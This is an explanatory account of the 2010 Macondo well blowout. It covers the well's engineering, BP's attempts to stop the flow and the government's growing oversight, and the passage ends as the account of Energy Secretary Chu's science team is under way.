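# Capping the Macondo well in 2010: how BP and the US government worked on an urgent technical fix

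## The well, the blowout and the 87 days

BP drilled the Macondo exploration well in the Gulf of Mexico, about 50 miles off Louisiana. On the evening of 20 April 2010, oil and gas rushed up the well and exploded on the drilling rig above it, the Deepwater Horizon. Eleven of the crew died, the rig sank, and oil ran into the sea until 15 July. It was the largest oil spill in US history. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which President Obama set up in May to investigate, put the total at more than four million barrels (a barrel is 42 US gallons), though BP disputed the government's figures.

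BP had no tested device for closing a well that was flowing freely under a mile of water, and the government had very few people who could judge BP's proposals. For twelve weeks the two tried a series of repairs, most of which failed. Their choices depended on how the well was built and on conditions inside it that they could not see.

### From the reservoir to the rig

The oil came from a layer of sandstone. Pinkston and Flemings (2019), in *Overpressure at the Macondo Well*, put the top of that layer at 17,740 feet below the sea surface, under 4,992 feet of water and nearly 13,000 feet of rock. The fluid in it was at about 12,050 pounds per square inch (psi), roughly 800 times the air pressure at sea level.

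A crew drilling such a well lines the hole with steel tubes called casings as it goes. Each new casing has to pass through the ones already in place, so the well narrows with depth, typically from three feet or more across at the sea floor to ten inches or less at the bottom. Cement fills the space between steel and rock. The ring-shaped gap between two casings, or between the outermost casing and the rock, is called an annulus. At Macondo, the innermost casing, known as the production casing, ran from the reservoir to the sea floor. Oil could climb either inside it or through the annulus around it, and during the spill nobody could be sure which route it had taken. The annulus was the more worrying route because the next casing out had pressure-relief disks in its wall that might let oil escape into the rock.

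During drilling, the crew fills the hole with drilling mud, a dense blend of fluids and weighting agents. The column of mud must press on the reservoir hard enough to keep oil and gas out of the well, but not so hard that the mud cracks the rock and drains away. Macondo needed mud weighing about 14 pounds per gallon, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*. A column of that mud from the rig to the reservoir exerts roughly 12,900 psi at the bottom, slightly more than the reservoir's own pressure.

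Oil weighs far less than mud. Using pressures that BP had measured before the blowout, Tyagi, Smith and Bourgoyne (2011) calculated in *Analysis of Well Containment and Control Attempts* that if the well were closed at the top while full of oil, the pressure inside it at the sea floor would be about 8,690 psi. The seawater outside exerts only about 2,200 psi, and this difference drove the spill.

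The well ended at the wellhead, a large steel fitting on the sea floor from which the production casing hung. On top of it stood the blowout preventer, a stack of valves 53 feet tall that weighed about 400 tons. Rig crews use a blowout preventer in everyday drilling and as the last defense in an emergency. Its lower part held five rams, steel devices that hydraulic pressure drives across the bore to close it. Three closed around drill pipe without cutting it. A fourth could cut casing but not seal the well. The fifth, the blind shear ram, was the only one that could cut drill pipe and seal the well.

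The upper part of the stack, called the lower marine riser package, held two annular preventers, which are tire-shaped rings of hard rubber that squeeze shut around a pipe. Narrow pipes called choke and kill lines entered the stack from the side so a crew could pump fluid in or let it out. BP later used these lines to force mud into the well and, when that failed, to draw off oil.

The riser, a steel pipe nearly a mile long, connected the blowout preventer to the rig, and the drill pipe ran down inside it. The Deepwater Horizon used thrusters and satellite positioning instead of anchors to stay over the well.

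### 20 to 24 April

The explosion happened at 9:51 p.m. on 20 April. Before leaving the rig, the crew tried to close the blowout preventer, but the oil and gas kept flowing. The rig burned until it sank at 10:22 a.m. on 22 April. The riser broke away from the rig and fell to the sea floor, still attached to the blowout preventer and bent into a kink just above it.

On 23 April Rear Admiral Mary Landry of the Coast Guard said that the blowout preventer appeared to have sealed the well, but warned that this was not guaranteed. By mid-afternoon remotely operated vehicles, the tethered unmanned submarines that did the work on the sea floor, had found oil leaking from the broken end of the riser. By the next morning they had found a second leak at the kink. *Stopping the Spill*, a draft paper by the staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, gives these dates. The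 U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2015) records a slightly different timeline, which BP and its opponents later agreed on for trial, with the first leaks discovered on 22 April and the leak at the kink on 28 April.

### The companies and agencies

- BP designed the well, directed the drilling and, as the "responsible party" under US law, had to stop the spill and pay for it.
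- Anadarko and MOEX were BP's partners, with 25 and 10 percent of the lease to BP's 65, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Macondo the well*.
- Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon and supplied its crew.
- Halliburton cemented the casings.
- Cameron manufactured the blowout preventer.
- Wild Well Control, a BP contractor, specialized in blowouts.
- Exxon, Shell and other competitors gave advice, first to BP and later to the government as well.
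- The Coast Guard had the legal authority to direct the response.
- The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, regulated offshore drilling and reviewed BP's procedures at the well.
- The Energy Department, under Secretary Steven Chu, brought in outside scientists and staff from three national laboratories in May.
- The US Geological Survey sent its director, Marcia McNutt, to Houston, and its scientists helped to judge whether the well could hold pressure.

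### Working under a mile of water

Nobody could go to the well, so remotely operated vehicles did all the work on its valves, bolts and hoses, steered by pilots watching video. BP followed the work from a control room in Houston, where screens showed the positions of about 20 ships, rigs and vehicles and live pictures of the leak, according to the Jackson School of Geosciences' *Uncharted Waters* (2013). Several of the ships needed to be over the same small patch of sea floor, with flammable gas rising beneath them, and their movements were agreed at a meeting at 8:30 each morning.

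Small faults caused long delays. On 21 April a vehicle tried to close one of the rams by plugging in a hydraulic line, but its pump failed and it had to return to the surface for repairs. Commission staff thought the vehicles on the scene may not have delivered enough hydraulic pressure to close the rams at all. Even routine work was slow at this depth. While drilling the well, the Deepwater Horizon's crew had needed more than 18 hours to lower a tool from the rig floor to the bottom of the hole.

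The deep water caused a further problem because cold and high pressure together turn natural gas and water into gas hydrate, an icelike solid. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill described the deepwater environment in its final report as "cold, dark, distant, and under high pressures". The US Geological Survey fact sheet *Gas hydrate in nature* reports that hydrate is widespread in ocean-bottom sediments at water depths beyond roughly 1,000 to 1,600 feet. Hydrate can also form in open water, and NOAA's *Methane Hydrate Stability* shows that at one site in the Gulf it can do so from the sea floor up to about 2,000 feet below the surface. If the same held at Macondo, equipment lowered to the well passed through some 3,000 feet of water in which any trapped gas could form hydrate. Gas was plentiful, since the oil in the Gulf's deep reservoirs typically has a good deal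 of it dissolved in it, as a committee of the National Academies noted.

Hydrate also forms quickly. Inside Climate News' *Did Deepwater Methane Hydrates Cause the BP Gulf Explosion?* (2010) describes a 2006 experiment on the sea floor near the site, in which a robotic arm held a clear tube over a stream of gas bubbles. Within minutes a white solid began to grow in the tube, and when the arm turned the tube over, the solid floated out.

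BP met the same effect on a larger scale on 7 May, as it lowered the cofferdam, a steel box 40 feet tall and weighing about 98 tons, over the end of the riser. Hydrates plugged the outlet for the oil at the top of the box, and the box began to float upward toward the ships. Commission staff attributed this to hydrates being lighter than water. Tyagi and colleagues calculated that hydrates alone could not have lifted the box, which would float only if its contents were less than 0.68 times as dense as water. Hydrate is about 0.9 times as dense as water, while the mixture of oil and gas from the well was about 0.58 times as dense. The hydrates therefore blocked the outlet, and the oil and gas collecting underneath lifted the box.

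Engineers can stop hydrate crystals from forming in two ways, by keeping seawater away from the gas or by injecting methanol. BP's later collection devices relied on one or the other.

### Collecting the oil or stopping the well

Engineers facing a blowout can try to catch the oil or stop the flow. They catch it by placing a dome, a cap or a tube at the leak and piping the oil up to a ship. This puts little or no extra pressure on the well, so a failed attempt won't necessarily make the spill worse. But the well keeps flowing, and the ships have to leave if a hurricane comes. The ships can also collect only as much oil as they can process. BP's first collection vessel, the Discoverer Enterprise, could process 15,000 barrels a day.

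Engineers can stop the flow of oil by closing a valve on top of the well or by pumping in mud until its weight holds the oil down. Both methods raise the pressure inside the well, and at Macondo nobody could inspect the casings and cement that would have to withstand it. If these had failed below the sea floor, oil could have pushed sideways into the rock, which the industry calls an underground blowout. The oil could then have risen through the sea floor, where no cap could contain it. Commission staff wrote that, in the worst case, a significant portion of the reservoir's roughly 110 million barrels could have been lost.

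The loss of the riser had also made the well harder to control with mud, because much lighter seawater had replaced a mile of the mud column. By simple arithmetic, 14-pound mud up to the sea floor and seawater above it would exert about 11,500 psi at the reservoir, less than the reservoir's pressure of 12,050 psi. The 16.4-pound mud in Tyagi and colleagues' analysis of the late May attempt would bring the total to about 13,100 psi if it stayed in the well.

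A relief well avoids the wreckage at the top of the damaged well. A second rig starts a new hole, about half a mile away in this case, and steers it to meet the first well close to the reservoir. The crew then pumps in mud and cement at the bottom. Mud that enters there has to travel the whole height of the well before it can escape, so its weight builds up on top of the reservoir. Mud pumped in at the wellhead can blow back out through the leak.

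Experts from industry and government told commission staff that a relief well was the only accepted remedy with a high probability of success, and it was the only one that BP's exploration plan for Macondo named. BP also had a spill response plan of more than 500 pages. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found that the plan's guidance on stopping a deepwater blowout amounted to trying the blowout preventer with remotely operated vehicles, drilling a relief well, and calling in experts.

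A relief well would be slow to drill. Doug Suttles, BP's chief operating officer for exploration and production, expected it to take about 100 days. The rig had to drill and line a new hole through some 13,000 feet of rock and then hit the old well, a steel tube less than a foot wide. The crew stopped repeatedly so that a contractor, Vector Magnetics, could measure where the old well lay. It took the first of its seventeen measurements on 24 June, 53 days into drilling, when the relief well was 16,270 feet deep. The last 1,700 feet took another 84 days, with interruptions for a tropical storm and for other work on the Macondo well. BP also drilled a second relief well as a backup because Interior Secretary Ken Salazar insisted on it.

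### The main attempts

BP could not let the oil flow for that long, so it tried other methods while the relief wells were being drilled. The table counts 20 April as day 0, so the flow stopped on day 86, as in the court's findings. The better-known figure of 87 days, from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, includes 20 April. Where the commission's dates differ by a day from those in the timeline agreed for trial, the table uses the commission's, except for the start of the backup relief well. The commission's staff counted three attempts at the top kill, while the trial timeline lists six.

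| Day | Date in 2010 | Attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 21 April–5 May | Closing the blowout preventer with remotely operated vehicles | Failed to seal the well |
| 12 | 2 May | Start of the first relief well | Reached the Macondo well on day 149 |
| 16–17 | 6–7 May | Cofferdam over the end of the riser | Hydrates plugged it; no oil collected |
| 26 | 16 May | Start of the second relief well | Backup only |
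| 26–35 | 16–25 May | Tube inserted into the end of the riser | Collected about 22,000 barrels |
| 36–38 | 26–28 May | Top kill: heavy mud, plus debris to clog the leak (the junk shot) | Failed |
| 39 | 29 May | Second blowout preventer on top of the first | Plan dropped |
| 44 | 3 June | "Top hat", a loose cap over the cut riser | Collected nearly 15,000 barrels a day by 8 June |
| 57 | 16 June | Choke line to the vessel Q4000 | Burned up to 10,000 barrels a day |
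| 83 | 12 July | Kill line to the vessel Helix Producer | Collected oil for about two days |
| 81–83 | 10–12 July | Installing the capping stack, a smaller blowout preventer with three rams | Installed without incident |
| 86 | 15 July | Closing the capping stack | Flow into the Gulf stopped |
| 105–107 | 3–5 August | Static kill: mud, then cement, into the closed well | Held the oil down; the cement passed its tests |
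| 149–150 | 16–17 September | Relief well meets the Macondo well | Cement sealed the annulus |
| 152 | 19 September | Announcement by Admiral Thad Allen, the National Incident Commander | Well "effectively dead" |

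## Who had the power to decide: BP, the Coast Guard and the regulator

For the first five weeks of the spill, the Coast Guard and MMS used little of their authority over BP. They approved most of its operations at the well one by one, but BP decided what to try next.

### The law in 2010

Two statutes and a set of regulations governed the response. The Clean Water Act gives the President authority over the removal of spilled oil. Congress strengthened that authority in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in Alaska. The regulations, known as the National Contingency Plan, set out who does what. The government wrote the first plan in 1968, after the tanker Torrey Canyon spilled 37 million gallons off England. The version in force in 2010 dated from 1994.

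For an offshore well, the responsible party is the company that holds the lease. It has an immediate duty to clean up a spill, and the plan tells officials to encourage it to do the work itself where practicable. *Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, gives two reasons for this. The company may know its own facility best, and because it must bear the cost in the end, it is more efficient for it to pay up front than for the government to sue later. The government therefore keeps little spill equipment of its own. Admiral Allen described this choice as intentional in the US Coast Guard's *National Incident Commander's Report* (2010).

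The government keeps the authority to direct the work. In coastal waters, that authority belongs to the Federal On-Scene Coordinator, a Coast Guard officer, who may simply supervise a company that is responding promptly. But if a spill substantially threatens public health or welfare, the coordinator must direct the whole response.

Federal officials had the legal power to overrule BP. The coordinator's authority comes from two powers the President holds under the Clean Water Act. Section 311(c) lets the President direct federal, state and private removal work, and section 311(e) lets the President issue orders to protect public health and welfare. In 1991 the President delegated both powers to the department that runs the Coast Guard, and they pass from there to the Coast Guard's commandant and its on-scene coordinators. Allen wrote that these powers allow the President to control virtually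 every aspect of a response and to make the company pay for it. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill called federal authority over the outer continental shelf "plenary", because the government both owns the oil there and regulates the drilling.

Federal officials also had reasons to watch BP closely. The Clean Water Act set a civil penalty of up to $1,000 for each barrel spilled, or up to $3,000 if the spill resulted from gross negligence, as the court later found. For four million barrels, the maximum would be $4 billion or $12 billion. BP thus shared the public's interest in stopping the oil quickly, but it stood to gain from a low estimate of how much was escaping. Commission staff saw a similar conflict over dispersants, the chemicals that break oil into droplets, because the harm from widely dispersed oil is harder to document than the harm from oil on a beach.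 A company also has a duty to its shareholders to limit spending, while the public wants as thorough a cleanup as possible.

### Unified Command

Rear Admiral Landry, who commanded the Coast Guard district for the Gulf, became Federal On-Scene Coordinator on 23 April and set up the Unified Area Command the same day. Rear Admiral James Watson succeeded her on 1 June, and Rear Admiral Paul Zukunft took over on 12 July, three days before the well was closed. The command ran the response from a Shell training center in Robert, Louisiana, setting strategy and allocating resources. Its members were the federal coordinator, coordinators from the states, and representatives of BP and Transocean. Its decisions did not have to be unanimous, and the federal coordinator made the final decision in a dispute.

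According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, the Unified Area Command recognized BP's Houston offices the same day as the command post for stopping the well. Officials therefore supervised that work from inside BP's building. They joined BP's handover meetings at 6:00 each morning and evening, and then its project team meetings. At 8:00 a.m. BP executives briefed Interior Secretary Salazar or his representative by telephone.

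On 29 April the government declared a "Spill of National Significance", a category it had never used before. Two days later Allen, then the Coast Guard's commandant, became National Incident Commander. The plan gives the holder of that post little to do beyond communicating with the public and coordinating resources nationally. Allen at first saw his job as drawing political pressure away from the Unified Area Command so that it could get on with the response. He held power over BP as commandant, not as National Incident Commander, and he kept it after he left that position on 25 May only because Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano had delegated authority under section 311(c) to him. She did not delegate authority under section 311(e), so any administrative order would have had to come from the on-scene coordinator.

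BP's people worked throughout this structure. At the command post in Houma, Louisiana, most Coast Guard positions had a BP counterpart, and in some chains of command a Coast Guard member reported to a BP employee. Watson considered BP's Doug Suttles his counterpart and thought the arrangement was similar to those in other spills he had handled.

BP had almost complete control at the well itself. It ran the remotely operated vehicles on the sea floor and directed the ships above. Such tight control made sense because a ship that strayed by a few feet could ruin an operation. But scientists who wanted pictures or samples of the leak also had to go through BP, and some of them grew frustrated.

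### How a procedure won approval

The cofferdam went through the approval process that applied for the rest of the spill:

1. A BP team in Houston drafted a detailed procedure.
2. MMS and Coast Guard officials in Houston took part in the drafting to identify hazards and reduce them. MMS covered the work at the well, and the Coast Guard covered ships, surface operations and firefighting.
3. Those officials approved the finished procedure and sent it to the Unified Area Command in Louisiana.
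4. Lars Herbst, the MMS regional director for the Gulf, or his deputy, Mike Saucier, reviewed and approved it again.
5. Landry, as Federal On-Scene Coordinator, gave the final go-ahead.

The approval process was fast. Officials approved the cofferdam procedure on 5 May, the day BP finished building the box, and BP began lowering it late the next evening. MMS approved the drilling permit for the first relief well one day after the application. But officials did not use the process for the earliest attempts to close the blowout preventer. MMS staff in the operations centers described themselves as observers. They told staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill that the emergency made formal approval unnecessary and that they were comfortable with the operations.

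The review was narrower than its five steps and two agencies suggest. Officials at each step checked much the same thing: whether BP could carry out the operation safely and within the regulations. MMS staff did not try to propose alternatives, estimate the chance of success or decide whether BP should perform an operation.

No government official substantively reviewed BP's plan for dealing with hydrates in the cofferdam or its forecast of how well the cofferdam would work. BP had told the Interior Department's leaders that the probability of success was "Medium/High". Suttles later told commission staff that BP's engineers had put the probability at 50 percent at best, and outside experts told the staff that people in the industry had widely expected hydrates to make the cofferdam fail. Officials would probably have learned this if they had called a few well-control specialists.

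A better forecast might not have changed anything, because BP had no other device ready and little to lose by trying the cofferdam, even if it was unlikely to work. The lack of technical review was more dangerous with the top kill at the end of May, because that operation put the well itself under pressure.

### Four or five people in Houston

The Minerals Management Service was the only federal agency responsible for understanding deepwater wells, and it had at most four or five employees in Houston to oversee BP's work. One of them compared the experience to standing in a hurricane. He worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half of the BP engineering meetings he was supposed to attend.

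More people would have helped MMS, but commission staff concluded that the shortage did not fully explain its limited role. In interviews, MMS employees described deeper oversight as beyond the agency's ability and outside its job. One thought BP and the wider industry had ten times the expertise MMS could bring to the problem. Another said the agency struggled to attract the most talented people because oil companies paid much more. A third said he could count on one hand the colleagues he would trust with the key decisions in an operation of this size.

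The Coast Guard could not supply the missing expertise, because its experience was in collecting and cleaning up oil on the surface. Some of its officers told commission staff that they had observed the first attempts to control the well more than they had taken part in them. BP briefed the Unified Area Command daily, but one Coast Guard official thought the briefings lacked sufficient detail. Responders looked elsewhere in the government, including the military, for people who understood blowouts, but found almost none.

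### The case for and against a federal takeover

Senior Interior Department officials asked at least two MMS employees what they would do if the government took over the effort to stop the well. Both said they would hire one of the major oil companies.

The argument for a government takeover was that BP had just lost control of the well, would pay a penalty for every barrel spilled, and controlled access to the evidence of how many had spilled. Allen wrote that the public did not trust the company to put the environment ahead of its shareholders. A government in direct command could at least have claimed to have no such conflict of interest.

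The government, however, had no engineers, ships or underwater vehicles to replace BP's. Another oil company would have had to learn the details of a damaged well while oil poured out of it, and MMS would have been no better able to judge that company's advice than BP's. The government would also have had trouble paying for the work. The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays the costs that a company does not, could spend at most $1 billion on one spill, and BP had reportedly spent more than $9.5 billion on the response by 19 September. The government could have ordered BP to keep paying, but it would then have depended on the cooperation of a company it had just removed.

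The two MMS employees' answer is therefore a strong argument against replacing BP, but it does not justify leaving BP's plans unexamined. The government mainly lacked people who could assess those plans independently. From May onward, it brought them in through Chu's science advisors, without taking over from BP.

In public, officials tried to show that they were in command. On 29 April, Coast Guard admiral Sally Brice-O'Hara called BP "our partner" at a press conference, and Napolitano quickly corrected her: "They are not our partner!" Salazar said the government would keep its "boot on the neck" of BP. The Coast Guard at first held joint press conferences with the company, as it did in other spills, but these stopped around the end of May, and Allen began giving a daily briefing alone.

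Many people nevertheless believed BP was in charge. They were watching live video of the well, the part of the response where BP had the most control. The workers they saw on beaches and skimming boats were mostly BP's contractors. BP also gave money directly to the states, starting with $25 million each for Louisiana, Mississippi, Alabama and Florida on 5 May.

In a Pew poll of 6–9 May, 38 percent of Americans approved of President Obama's handling of the spill and 36 percent disapproved. In a USA Today/Gallup poll reported on 27 May, 60 percent said the government was doing a poor job. The questions differed, so the figures do not measure a trend precisely, but they explain the pressure on the White House. Obama promised to triple the federal workforce on the spill, although Coast Guard officers believed they were already using everything they had. They complied and tracked their progress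 in a regular report called "Status on Tripling".

None of this helped officials understand BP's procedures better. The public was largely right about who ran the work at the well in May. Commission staff found that BP set the strategy throughout that month, with limited government oversight.

### Three steps toward real approval

The government tightened its control in three steps. The table again counts 20 April as day 0.

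| Step | Date in 2010 | Day | Share of the spill already over | Days until the flow stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials insist on joining BP's closed meeting | 28 May | 38 | 44% | 48 |
| Watson requires BP to submit decisions for review | 19 June | 60 | 70% | 26 |
| Allen requires his own approval at key points | 8 July | 79 | 92% | 7 |

On the night of 28 May, after the last attempt at the top kill, BP's teams met in Houston to work out why it had failed. Herbst and Admiral Kevin Cook, whom Allen had sent to Houston as his representative, walked into one of several closed meetings and said they had a right to be there. Government officials had apparently never insisted on this before, and the BP staff were surprised. Commission staff described it as a turning point, although it involved no new legal power. From then on BP presented its plans to Chu's advisors and to government scientists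 in Houston as well as to MMS and the Coast Guard.

Watson, who took over as Federal On-Scene Coordinator four days later, was more willing to give BP orders. In a letter on 8 June, he told the company to set up systems that could safely collect the oil and gas from the well, and to produce a plan within 72 hours. A Coast Guard official told commission staff that the letter was meant to increase both the government's visibility and its involvement.

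Watson's letter of 19 June went further, requiring BP to submit its plans for government review before taking any action to contain the well. BP had to include conceptual drawings and describe what the equipment and procedures could and could not do. MMS had not taken up these technical questions in early May. The letter formalized a kind of review that the government had already been doing for about three weeks.

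In his letter of 8 July to Bob Dudley, who by then headed BP's response in the Gulf, Allen required BP to get his personal approval at key "decision points". According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, he also asked for a timeline for installing the capping stack, contingency plans, a plan for pressure-testing the well, a schedule for the relief well and a plan for handling the oil that reached the surface. On 9 July he allowed BP to install the capping stack but not to close it. On 13 July he used the same authority to postpone the test of the closed well by a day.

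Allen later counted 17 directives he had issued to BP aimed at stopping the flow. Commission staff believed the letter of 8 July was his first directive about BP's plans for controlling the well. If both are right, Allen issued no such directive in the first 78 days.

BP carried out the top kill, its most forceful intervention up to then, before the government had a settled way of reviewing such plans on their merits. It later installed and closed the capping stack under all three of the tighter rules. Oversight may not be why the stack worked and the top kill failed, since BP had been working on ways to cap the well since April and had learned from its failures.

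### Disagreements among the official reviews

Allen and the commission's staff drew different lessons. In his report for the US Coast Guard, Allen argued that the National Contingency Plan was sound but that the public and politicians had not accepted it, which he called the plan's "social and political nullification". Many people could not accept that the polluter had a lawful place in the response, and some state and local officials resisted federal direction because they were used to leading after hurricanes, with federal support. Allen insisted that the company "does not direct or oversee the response".

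That description fits the cleanup better than the work at the well. The Coast Guard knew how to manage skimmers and boom, and Allen's report covers a response by more than 47,000 people, most of whom had nothing to do with the well. Allen also explicitly leaves it to other reviewers to assess the Unified Area Command's performance. On the work at the well, the staff's account of May is better supported than Allen's report because it rests on interviews with officials who were in Houston at the time and described how little they could do.

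Commission staff and Allen also proposed different remedies. The staff suggested that the plan should distinguish between matters the company knows more about than the government, such as stopping a well, and matters the government knows at least as much about. They also proposed closer oversight wherever the company's interests are likely to diverge from the public's. By that reasoning, government or independent scientists should have measured the flow from the start. Allen wanted to keep the basic structure, but he recommended that the President appoint the National Incident Commander and that the post carry both section 311 powers.

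At hearings on the spill, Allen had also raised the more radical idea that an independent person with no duty to BP's shareholders could have represented the company and approved its spending through a blind trust. Commission staff mentioned a similar possibility but had not fully considered it. Allen withdrew the idea in his report, saying that the press had mistaken it for a recommendation to change the plan. He preferred to let the existing rules work but did not show that the idea was unworkable.

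The US Coast Guard's *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review (ISPR)* (2011) was more favorable to the people involved and harsher on the preparations. Its team of federal and state officials, with advisors from industry and a conservation representative, interviewed many of the responders. The review reported that the command system had worked as intended and that BP and Coast Guard personnel had shown "unity of effort". It found no evidence that the two had colluded. These findings are compatible with the staff's criticism, since two organizations can work together smoothly when one defers to the other.

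The same team found that the Coast Guard's spill program had atrophied over the previous decade. Some local response plans still had sections marked "To Be Developed". BP's own response plan had complied with the government's standards, so the team recommended a thorough review of those standards.

Senior officials were also poorly prepared. The Coast Guard held an exercise for a spill of national significance in March 2010, a month before the blowout, but no cabinet members took part. When Allen called a meeting of the National Response Team, the group of federal agencies that gives advice in a major spill under the plan, cabinet members and agency heads joined instead of the designated representatives, and the team ended up briefing them. The Energy Department had no role in the plan, yet Chu and his scientists eventually held a veto over BP's actions at the well. Commission staff saw some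 merit in this flexibility, but they thought the improvisation had left responders and the public unsure who had authority.

*BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides*, a post on the environmental-law blog Legal Planet, agreed with both parts of the staff's verdict, calling the government's capacity to oversee the disaster "pathetic" and the eventual response "truly impressive". The trial did not settle the matter. The parties agreed on which laws had applied but deliberately left open whether everyone had always followed them.

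The basic arrangement remained in place after the spill. Under NWAC's *Northwest Area Contingency Plan* (2020), the federal government, the state and the responsible party each provide an on-scene coordinator, and the three share authority over response decisions.

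## How the Energy Secretary's science team was built and how it worked

The government found most of its reviewers through the Energy Department, whose laboratory scientists had extensive expertise in nuclear weapons but very little in oil spills. The first reviewers arrived in early May but had no settled roles until mid-June, after BP had already attempted the cofferdam and the top kill.

### Recruiting the scientists

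Staff from three national laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, came first, with arrangements made partly by David Hayes, the Deputy Secretary of the Interior. They began by helping BP work out the condition of the well and the blowout preventer. Marcia McNutt, the director of the US Geological Survey, traveled to the Gulf with Interior Secretary Salazar on 4 May. On 7 May he asked her to stay in Houston and oversee the effort to stop the well.

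The cofferdam failed that evening. At a cabinet meeting on 10 May, President Obama asked Chu to help BP contain the oil, according to Physics Today's *Steven Chu to lead White House response to oil slick* (2010). Staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill thought the cofferdam's failure might have prompted this request. On 11 May, Chu called several prominent scientists and asked them to join him in Houston for a meeting with BP at 6:30 a.m. the next day.

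Chu had won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1997 and had directed Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The main members of his team were:

- Tom Hunter, Chu's principal deputy for the effort, was about to retire as director of Sandia. He had worked there for 43 years, mostly on nuclear weapons.
- Richard Garwin, a physicist retired from IBM, had helped to design the first hydrogen bomb. He had also helped to put out the oil well fires in Kuwait after the 1991 Gulf War.
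- Alexander Slocum, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, held more than sixty patents and had done some work on drilling design.
- George Cooper had headed the petroleum engineering program at the University of California, Berkeley.
- Arun Majumdar directed the Energy Department's agency for advanced energy research.

Cooper was the only petroleum engineer among them, although Garwin and Slocum had some experience with wells or drilling.

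The Department of the Interior's *Secretaries Salazar and Chu Lead Administration Team* (2010), a press release from the day of the first meeting, has a slightly different list, which leaves out Majumdar and includes Jonathan Katz, an astrophysicist at Washington University in St. Louis. A week later, on 19 May, the Energy Department confirmed that it had removed Katz because of writings on his website, as Salter (2010) reported for the Associated Press. After the first sessions in Houston, Katz had told St. Louis Public Radio (2010) that unless you know something will work, "you plan for the contingency in which it doesn't." The remaining advisors later pressed the same point on BP.

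Chu wanted outsiders on his team. In a mid-May interview with The Atlantic, which Relevant Science's *Chu Interviewed* (2010) reprints, he argued that experts who are used to working in a certain way find it harder to consider a wide range of ideas. BP and the oil industry already had most of the relevant specialists, so the government could contribute more by bringing "fresh eyes". He compared his team to the panel that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, saying that most of its members were not rocket or aeronautics experts. The comparison was not close, because the Challenger commission included the astronauts Neil Armstrong and Sally Ride, as well as Joe Sutter, who had led the design of the Boeing 747.

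Some of the laboratory staff knew about accidents, but not about oil wells. Art Ratzel, a Sandia manager who worked on the response, noted that he had taken part in studies of several earlier disasters, but none like this one (Ratzel 2011, *Experiences in Supporting Deepwater Horizon Accident Recovery Efforts*).

The Energy Department also had ties to BP. Democracy Now!'s *Energy Secretary Chu Tied to BP* (2010) reported that in 2007 the company had awarded most of a $500 million grant to the Berkeley laboratory that Chu then directed. Steven Koonin, then BP's chief scientist, had selected the laboratory. By 2010 he was an under secretary in Chu's department, and he stayed out of the response because of his ties to BP. A department spokeswoman said that Chu "has never had a financial interest in BP", according to a New York Times article quoted in Angry Asian Man's *energy secretary steven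 chu's share history with bp* (2010). Her answer did not address the grant. Despite these ties, people at BP later complained that Chu's team asked for too much.

### From helping BP to reviewing it

At first the scientists were there to assist BP. "To the extent BP wants it, we can give advice," Chu said in the Atlantic interview. The advisors had no formal place in the Unified Command and first had to learn how deepwater wells work. After the meeting on 12 May, they took part mostly by conference call.

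After the top kill failed at the end of May, BP began presenting its plans to the scientists for review. On 18 June Chu emailed the advisors and some of the laboratory staff to describe their larger role. Scientific American's *How Science Stopped BP's Gulf of Mexico Oil Spill* quotes an email he sent them around that time that borrowed a line from the film *The Guns of Navarone*: "Your bystanding days are over!" The Coast Guard's letter of 19 June then made the review compulsory.

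By that point each group had a defined job:

| Group | Members | Location | Work from mid-June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science advisors | Garwin, Slocum, Cooper, Majumdar and others, led by Chu and Hunter | Mostly on conference calls | Made their own analyses, questioned BP's plans, and gave "homework" to the laboratory staff |
| On-site scientists | Staff of the three laboratories and the US Geological Survey | BP's Houston offices | Analyzed BP's plans and data for the advisors, and for BP when it asked |
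| Home laboratories | Specialists and supercomputers | Around the country | Supported the on-site scientists |
| MMS and Coast Guard | The officials already overseeing BP | Houston and Louisiana | Looked for hazards in BP's procedures |
| Deciding officials | Chu, Salazar, McNutt, Hunter, Allen, and Carol Browner of the White House energy and climate office | Washington and the Gulf region | Made the government's decisions |

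According to a Department of Energy fact sheet, the laboratories kept a small group of at least six to eight experts in Houston at any time. More than 150 laboratory employees had directly supported the response when the fact sheet was written, so most of the work happened elsewhere. The department's *Deepwater Horizon Source Control* (2010), a set of slides from 30 June, calls this arrangement "Reach Back to Labs".

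In a typical review, BP presented a plan to the advisors and the on-site scientists. The scientists wrote their own analysis, which the advisors used to question BP. BP had to show how it would deal with the problems the advisors raised. The advisors then reported to the officials who made the decisions. MMS and the Coast Guard still had to approve the detailed procedure, as they had since April.

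The groups overlapped at the top. Hunter and McNutt connected the on-site scientists to the advisors and also helped make the final decisions. Chu led the questioning and helped weigh the answers. This overlap saved time because the officials did not need anyone to explain the engineering to them. It also meant that a mistake shared by the advisors could pass straight into a government decision, since some of the same people would be judging it.

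In May Chu had mostly looked for broad ability, but the team became more specialized as the government learned enough about the problem to look for particular skills. In mid-June the government created a Well Integrity Team to advise on whether BP could safely close the well. *Scientific basis for safely shutting in the Macondo Well* (Hickman, Hsieh and colleagues, 2012) describes it as a group of earth scientists, most of them from the US Geological Survey, together with engineers from the three laboratories. Peter Flemings, a geoscientist at the University of Texas, joined in mid-July because he knew about drilling, seismic data and the pressure of fluids in rock, all of which the team needed by then. According to the Jackson School of Geosciences, Chu's assistant telephoned him and asked him to join a web conference a few hours later. It says he took part and was in Houston within a couple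 of days.

### Planning for the worst case

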